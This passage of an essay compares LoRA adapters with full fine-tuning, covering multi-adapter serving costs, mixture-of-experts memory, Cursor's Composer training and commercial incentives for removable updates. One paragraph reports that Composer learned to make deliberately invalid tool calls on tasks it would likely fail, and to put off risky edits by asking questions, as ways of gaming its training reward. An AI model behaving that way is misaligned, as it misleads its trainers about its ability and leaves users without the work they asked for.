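*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) extended this to thousands of adapters. The system stores them all in main memory and uses the waiting requests to predict which ones to load next. Adapters and the cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far, both need GPU memory, so S-LoRA keeps them in one pool of equal-sized pages. An adapter matrix of rank 64 takes the same space there as a cache block for 64 tokens. S-LoRA's throughput was up to four times that of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program.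 At the time, vLLM had no real support for adapters, and it was tested with a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter.

vLLM and its rival SGLang have since adopted these ideas. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, reviewed 62 systems and found that both programs can now load and unload adapters while running. The gains that papers report over vLLM range from a few per cent to 57.9-fold. They can't be ranked, because "vLLM" stands for at least five different set-ups in these papers, including merged copies and the base model with no adapters at all.

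### What mixed batches cost in speed

The overhead of mixing adapters rises with the number in use at once. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a September 2026 version of vLLM on H100s and varied the number of adapters while keeping the batch fixed at 256 requests.

| Model | Time per token, 8 adapters | Time per token, 128 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.91 ms | 48.82 ms |
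| Mistral-7B | 35.72 ms | 80.04 ms |

With 128 adapters, each user of the larger model would get about 12 tokens a second instead of 28. This slowdown is larger than Punica's 2 milliseconds, probably because Punica limited its batches to 32 requests.

Much of the slowdown comes from the software. vLLM reserves enough GPU work for each adapter to handle the entire batch, even if only two requests use it. When Li and colleagues matched the reserved work to the actual requests, throughput with 128 adapters rose 2.33-fold on the smaller model and 2.44-fold on the larger one, without skipping any of the adapters' calculations. Switching off some adapters partway through an answer raised the total gains to 2.56-fold and 3.02-fold, but lowered accuracy by an average of 1.82 percentage points. With only four adapters, the full system was 4 to 12% faster than vLLM.

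Operators with a few dozen adapters may therefore lose little speed by using standard software. It is harder to tell what happens with thousands, because the median system in Kliukovkin's review used 20 adapters in its main test, and many of the larger tests used random weights or copies of a few trained adapters. The 128 adapters in *LoRazor* were copies of four.

Separate adapters also prevent some reuse of the cache. If several customers ask about the same long document, a server with one model can process it once and reuse the result. A result computed with one adapter is generally invalid for another, so the server has to process the document again for each adapter. Nine of the systems in the review try to avoid this repetition, but nearly all of them either change the model's answers slightly or need specially trained adapters.

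### Mixture-of-experts models

Adapters take up much more memory on mixture-of-experts models because each of the alternative feed-forward blocks, or experts, usually gets its own adapter. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) calculated the size of a rank-64 adapter for several models.

| Model | Experts per layer | Model size | Adapter size | Adapters per 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
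| Llama 3 8B | – | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 474 |
| Llama 3 70B | – | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 59 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 128 | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 16 |

The Qwen adapter is a tenth the size of its model, and the Llama 3 8B adapter is about a seventy-fifth. The K2 adapter would take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Fireworks tells its customers that an adapter is "only megabytes", which is true for small models but not for K2.

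If the adapters in demand don't all fit on the GPUs, requests have to wait for space. In one experiment, four copies of Mixtral, each on two GPUs, served 256 adapters. The target was to return the first token within a quarter of a second for 95% of requests. When only a small share of the adapters fitted in GPU memory, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds. The GPUs also ran half-empty batches, because the requests that could have filled them needed adapters that weren't loaded.

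Adding more copies of the model provides little extra room for adapters, since each copy fills most of the new memory with the same base weights. InfiniLoRA instead keeps the adapters on separate GPUs that all the copies share. At each expert layer, the model sends its intermediate results to the adapter server and continues its own calculation while it waits. In tests, this allowed about three times as many requests within the time limits, though the paper gives 3.05 as an average in one place and as a maximum in another. The system needs very fast connections between GPUs. Only three of the 62 systems in Kliukovkin's review target mixture-of-experts models.

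Using smaller adapters may be simpler. In its mixture-of-experts experiment, Thinking Machines divided the rank by the number of experts active for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B uses eight, so a nominal rank of 64 becomes rank 8 in each expert, which would shrink the 6.18-gigabyte adapter to roughly 0.8 gigabytes.

### A fleet of 100 custom models

Suppose a company runs 100 custom versions of a model with 7 billion weights, and each version generates an average of 10 tokens a second, or about 13,000 short replies a day. Suppose also that a GPU costs $10 an hour, which is Fireworks AI's 2026 list price for a B200 used for dedicated training. Serving may cost more or less, but the comparison depends mainly on the number of GPUs.

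With a dedicated GPU for each version, the company pays $1,000 an hour for GPUs that sit almost idle, because all 100 versions together generate only 1,000 tokens a second. In tests by Li and colleagues, vLLM generated 1,650 tokens a second on one H100 with 128 adapters on Mistral-7B. A single shared GPU could therefore serve all 100 versions for $10 an hour, which would cut the cost of a million tokens from $278 to $2.78. With a second GPU as a backup, sharing would still cost one-fiftieth as much as dedicated GPUs.

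Giving each version of a small model its own GPU is wasteful, though. Each full copy takes up 14 gigabytes, so about ten could share a B200 and still leave room for their caches. The fleet would then need ten GPUs, and adapters would be ten times cheaper instead of 100 times. Software can also compress the differences between fully fine-tuned models and their shared base. DeltaZip, one of the systems in Kliukovkin's review, served 32 full updates this way. A company that needs a model for only two hours a day can also shut it down the rest of the time.

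The advantage of sharing also shrinks as traffic grows. At 80.04 milliseconds per step, a batch of 256 requests with 128 adapters produces about 3,200 tokens a second. A dedicated GPU should produce at least 7,200, judging by the 35.72 milliseconds each step takes with eight adapters. The table uses these rates, which assume full batches and ignore the time spent reading prompts.

| Tokens per second for each version | Shared GPUs | Shared cost per hour | Dedicated GPUs | Dedicated cost per hour |
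|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $10 | 100 | $1,000 |
| 100 | 4 | $40 | 100 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | 32 | $320 | 100 | $1,000 |
| 3,200 | 100 | $1,000 | 100 | $1,000 |
| 5,000 | 157 | $1,570 | 100 | $1,000 |

The two options cost the same when each version generates about 3,200 tokens a second, a little under half of what a dedicated GPU can produce. Better software would raise that threshold. An operator could also avoid the extra cost in the last row by sending each version's requests to its own GPU, but that would turn the shared fleet into a dedicated one.

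Real traffic is rarely this even. Kliukovkin cites a provider with more than a thousand adapters for one model, where the five most popular received over 70% of requests. That provider could merge each of the five into its own copy of the model, which would run at full speed, and serve the rest from a shared copy. Fireworks sells both arrangements and describes the cost of serving each extra adapter on a shared deployment as "close to zero". That is accurate as long as the deployment has spare capacity and the adapters fit in memory.

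For a small model, serving costs can easily outweigh the difference in training costs. Fireworks AI's three-task training run costs $91.79 at its per-token price for adapters. An extra 8.6% would add about $8, less than the price of renting one B200 GPU for an hour. If the fully fine-tuned model then needs its own GPU, keeping it running costs $240 a day.

Even one dedicated copy of a larger model is expensive. At 16 bits per weight, a model the size of Kimi K2 fills about 12 B200 GPUs, which cost $2,880 a day whether or not anyone uses them. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would reduce that to about three GPUs and $720 a day for each custom version.

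## Will commercial pressure favour full updates?

How much an adapter saves depends on how many versions of a model a company runs. A developer that ships one model to everyone has no other versions that could share the base model. A provider that hosts thousands of customers' versions could hardly operate without sharing one base model among them. A company that adapts an open model for its own product is somewhere in between. The best-documented example of this middle case is Cursor, which makes a programming tool and updates every weight.

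### Who gains from a shared base model

An adapter makes commercial sense when

g × v < S

where g is the quality it gives up in percentage points, v is what one point earns per day, and S is what the adapter saves per day.

For a developer with one model, S is small. Serving takes the same GPUs whether the last update was dense or a merged adapter, so the only saving is in training. In reinforcement learning, even that saving is modest. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano estimated that training needs about three times as much arithmetic as generating the attempts, if the software is efficient. An adapter removes at most a third of the training arithmetic, so by his estimate it removes at most a quarter of the total. But v can be enormous because every user gets the same model, so even a small lead in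 quality can outweigh the saving.

This reasoning shows what OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon would gain from full updates to their main models, but it doesn't establish which weights they actually change. Any of them that also hosts customised versions for clients has a reason to use adapters for those versions. Apple let outside developers attach adapters to its on-device model, so every app could share one base model. If the reply in the developer forum is right, Apple is dropping that support.

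Most of a hosting provider's business depends on the saving from sharing one base model among customers' versions. Many of these versions get little traffic, and sharing can cut the cost of serving them by a factor of ten to a hundred. The Decoder reports that LoRA also lets Thinking Machines' Tinker service run several customers' training jobs in parallel on the same hardware.

Whether a company with its own product gains from full updates depends on its traffic. Suppose a small firm handles 10,000 requests a day and earns five cents from each one its model gets right. One percentage point of accuracy is worth $5 a day. If an adapter lets the firm share a GPU and saves it the $240 a day it would spend renting its own, the firm comes out ahead even if accuracy falls by 40 points. A company with 10 million such requests a day earns $5,000 a day from one point. It keeps its own GPUs busy anyway,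 so it saves nothing by sharing, and an accuracy gain too small to measure could cover the cost of full fine-tuning.

### How Cursor trains Composer

Cursor has spent heavily on changing the open models it starts from. Post-training Composer 1.5 took more computing power than pretraining its base model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes a successor that starts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

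Cursor trained the model in two main stages. It first continued pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code, and ended that stage with a short supervised phase. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in environments that imitate real sessions in its tool. The report states that reinforcement learning updated "the full parameter set", and it mentions no adapter in continued pretraining. For the next version, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an optimiser that works directly on the model's attention and expert matrices during continued pretraining.

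The table gives scores from the Composer 2 report. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's engineers, and the other two tests are public. Cursor produced all the scores itself except Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench, which it took from the public leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base model) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
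| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 improved most on Cursor's own tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it gained less than a point over its base model, Kimi K2.5, if we use Moonshot's own figure of 73.0 for Kimi. Much of what Composer 2 learned may therefore be how to work well inside Cursor's tool, and the reinforcement learning experiments with small adapters suggest that an adapter could learn some of that. But these scores only compare Composer 2 with its base model and its rivals, so they don't show how an adapter would have done with the same training.

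Cassano justifies changing all the weights by comparing a model to a storage drive with a fixed number of bits. Cursor cares about one task, so it wants every bit to serve that task. On this view, forgetting unrelated knowledge is useful because it makes room, though most developers try to prevent it. An adapter leaves the base weights unchanged, so they keep whatever they hold about poetry or chemistry. The idea is plausible, but nobody at Cursor gives figures for how much room full training frees or how much the extra room helps.

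Cassano also credits specialisation for Composer's low price. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 in its fast mode cost an average of $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Specialising may well let a smaller model compete with a larger one. But K2.5 uses 32 billion weights per token before and after training, so it would be just as cheap to run with a merged adapter as with a full update. Full updates lower the price only if they let Cursor choose a smaller model than it could with an adapter.

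#### Sending only the differences

After each training step, Cursor sends its clusters only what has changed in the model's weights. This avoids most of the data transfer that would seem to make full updates less attractive than adapters. Each part of the training cluster keeps a copy of its previous upload, compares it with the new weights and uploads the compressed difference to shared storage. Clusters in the United States and Europe download the differences and rebuild the full model.

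Sending only the differences works because many stored weights don't change in a single step. The Composer 2 report puts the differences at "a handful of gigabytes". Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which ran the clusters that generated Composer's attempts, said in the interview that they might be 20 times smaller than the one-terabyte model, or about 50 gigabytes. Both figures are below the 64 gigabytes of a rank-32 adapter for a model of this size, though a developer could compress the changes to an adapter too. The rebuilt weights match the trainer's exactly. Sending an update usually takes less than a minute, and generation pauses for about 30 seconds while the new weights load.

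Cursor could store each of these small differences, but they are not separable updates, because every step builds on the ones before it.

#### A new model every five hours

Cursor also trains on how its customers respond. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, checks the new model for regressions and releases it. In tests with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor evidently values small improvements highly, since it updates its model several times a day for gains of this size.

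Keeping a separate adapter for each cycle would be awkward at this pace. If each adapter had rank 16, after 27 days the adapters for a 4096 by 4096 matrix would together hold as many weights as the matrix. Cursor could instead keep training a single adapter, but then it could remove only the whole accumulated update, not one cycle's changes.

Cursor's Composer model learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, because Cursor was discarding those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. In both cases, Jackson and colleagues describe changing how they calculated rewards. They don't describe withdrawing the update that had introduced the behaviour while keeping later ones, which a separable update would have made easier.

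Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Offering them would give Cursor some of a host's incentives, since many organisations could share one Composer base. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether those versions would use adapters.

#### From an open model to its own

Cursor saw open models as a quick way to get a product to users. Cassano hoped later versions would start from Cursor's own model. Composer 2.5 still used Kimi K2.5, but when Cursor announced it, the company said it was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

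Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported the first joint model in July. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, and Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6 as an early look at what the two could build together. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that Cursor had become Grok Build by 30 November. Cursor, the clearest case of a company fully retraining an open model, is therefore now part of a company that trains its own. Firms without access to that much hardware may not follow the same path.

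### What the training services sell

Thinking Machines built Tinker on LoRA. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported its general release in December 2025, with support for the trillion-weight Kimi K2. In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation still described the service as offering LoRA, "not full fine-tuning". The company's LoRA guide confirmed the restriction in July, the latest month for which the documentation settles whether Tinker offers full updates. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), an anniversary post from October, refers to "the full range of fine-tuning methods", but that could simply mean supervised training and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't establish that Tinker now offers full updates.

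The company has different incentives for its own models. In July 2026 it released Inkling, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that it was focusing on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. In November it followed with a model of 594 billion weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the improvement to better training at every stage, including "a large, unified RL run", but doesn't specify in its summary which weights that run changed. Customers can fine-tune the finished model on Tinker, so a company can sell adapters as a service and still put most of its effort into a single shared model.

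Frequent model releases also shorten an adapter's useful life. Inkling 2 Small came out less than four months after Inkling, so a customer who planned to keep adding separate adapters to one base model for years would have had to stay on an old model.

Fireworks AI sells both LoRA and full training. In *Kimi K2.5 is Live on Fireworks*, the company introduced a private preview of full reinforcement learning for Kimi K2.5 and offered it as "an additional lever" for quality to companies already using LoRA. By April 2026, its documentation advised customers to stay with LoRA if it met their targets, and to switch to full training when LoRA's quality stopped improving. In its wider training preview, Fireworks AI called LoRA "the right starting point" but claimed, without giving an experiment as support, that full training changes behaviour in ways that adapters can't.

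Fireworks's later advice puts more weight on trying an adapter. In its guide to training Kimi K3, the company argues that an adapter of some rank will almost always be enough for a single, well-defined task. It also recommends testing LoRA even where full fine-tuning seems to win, because the reason for the difference may not be obvious. Its experiments on artificial tasks support this, since better learning rates, more varied data or longer training closed most of the gaps between the two methods. Fireworks profits whichever method a customer chooses, so its advice is probably less biased than that of a company selling only one. But it has an interest in the sequence it recommends, in which customers start cheaply on shared hardware and later move to dedicated training.

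Switching from adapters to full updates takes little work. In one Fireworks interface, a developer requests a full update by setting the adapter's rank to zero. Fireworks also copied the commands of Tinker's interface, so a Tinker customer can move to full updates on Fireworks with few code changes. This puts some pressure on services that offer only adapters. Today's defaults could also change quickly if one method proved clearly better.

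### The case for full updates

When leading models score close together, a gap of a few points changes their order. In March 2026, Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex at 59.1 and Opus 4.6 at 58.2. Fireworks AI's best adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 4.29 points on its three-task mixture. The same loss would have put Composer 2 at about 57, behind both competitors. The Fireworks gap closed with three times as much training, but a competitor could use that extra compute to improve a full update instead.

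Strong products also need continued pretraining, where adapters have done worst. To test how it affects the finished agent, Cursor gave three copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion weights different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same supervised training and reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. So if an adapter learns less than a full update from billions of tokens of code, the agent may still be worse at the end. This supports full updates only for continued pretraining, since a developer could still use an adapter for reinforcement learning.

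Reinforcement learning may come to need larger adapters. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the point where the model went wrong. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake. The model with the reminder then served as a teacher for the model without it, so a single session could provide far more information than a pass-or-fail score.

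Composer 2's results also suggest that it learned new solutions, not just to pick ones it already knew. If reinforcement learning only made familiar solutions more likely, the model would succeed more often on a single attempt, but not on the best of many attempts. Both measures improved throughout Composer's training. This weakens the argument that reinforcement learning needs only a slight adjustment, though it doesn't prove that the change was too large for an adapter.

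### The case for adapters

The best evidence for adapters comes from reinforcement learning, which companies are spending more on. Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold between Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 without changing the pretrained model. If much of the future improvement comes from reinforcement learning, and well-tuned adapters continue to match full fine-tuning there, full updates may have almost no quality advantage to justify them.

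As models grow, fewer companies can also afford full updates. Moonshot's leading open model grew from about 1 trillion weights in Kimi K2.5 to 2.8 trillion in K3, and the memory needed to train every weight grows in proportion. Cassano said that Cursor had tens of thousands of GPUs. Few companies with a product to customise have nearly as many, but many can pay for a small adapter run on shared hardware. The gap between full updates and adapters may also shrink as models grow, as it did from the smallest to the largest models in Baseten's experiments.

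For many companies, whether to train at all matters much more than which weights to train. Fireworks AI reports that Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, trained a model that writes code without errors 93% of the time. Vercel's technology chief compared this with 62% for the off-the-shelf model Sonnet 3.5. In routing support tickets to the right department, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights scored 80.91%, compared with 71.93% for Gemini Flash. Fireworks doesn't say whether these models used adapters. But a company that can gain 9 or 31 points by training has little reason to delay over the one or two more that full updates might add.

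The two forecasts mostly concern different models. Adapters will probably be the default for customised models with modest traffic, which could be most models by number. Full updates will probably remain common for the few models that serve most requests, as long as their developers can measure a benefit. Companies with one busy product and a fairly narrow task are the hardest to predict, because they can afford full training but may gain nothing from it over a well-tuned adapter.

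Even if adapters become the default in training, developers may not keep them separate from the base weights. A company with one heavily used model has good reason to merge the adapter into those weights for speed. After that, it has no commercial reason to keep A and B unless it expects to need them.

### Who would pay for a removable update?

Customers reward low prices and speed. Cursor charged $0.50 per million input tokens for Composer 2.5 and $3.00 for a faster, equally capable variant, which it made the default. Customers will also accept a slightly weaker model if it is much cheaper. Composer 2 scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5.4 on Cursor's own benchmark, and Cursor promoted it partly on cost. For most users, a removable update makes the model neither cheaper nor faster. Answers may arrive more slowly if the provider keeps many adapters separate and batches requests for different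 adapters together.

Companies that sell adapters mainly advertise benefits other than the ability to remove them. Fireworks emphasises low training and serving costs and quick experiments, and its guides don't cite a regulation or safety commitment as a reason to choose LoRA. Customers of a shared service get separate updates because keeping them separate is the cheapest way to host them.

A regulator could create more demand for adapters, depending on what it required. If a rule required developers to be able to return to an earlier model, they could comply by keeping the old weights. Adapters would have an advantage only if developers had to withdraw one update and keep the later ones, or remove the influence of one customer's data without retraining everything. Likewise, a voluntary promise to roll back a dangerous model wouldn't favour adapters, but a promise to remove one harmful skill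 within a day might, if the developer had trained that skill in its own adapter.

The earlier inequality gives a rough idea of what such a requirement would be worth. With a chance p per day of having to withdraw an update, and an extra cost C of doing so after full fine-tuning, an adapter makes sense when

g × v < S + pC

Suppose the busy company, which earns $5,000 a day from one point of accuracy, saves nothing by sharing a base. Each year it has a 10% chance of having to withdraw an update, and it would then spend $1 million redoing the later ones. The expected cost is $100,000 a year, or $274 a day. To avoid that cost, the company should accept a loss of about 0.05 points of accuracy, which is much less than most experiments could detect. If the withdrawal would cost $100 million, perhaps because the company had to take its product offline, the acceptable loss rises to about 5 points.

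These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a large developer is unlikely to accept a visible loss of quality for separability alone, unless a failure would be very expensive. Separability could still decide the choice when the two methods perform equally well, as they often do in reinforcement learning. The developer can then keep the adapter in storage and serve a merged copy at full speed, so the option to remove the update later costs almost nothing.
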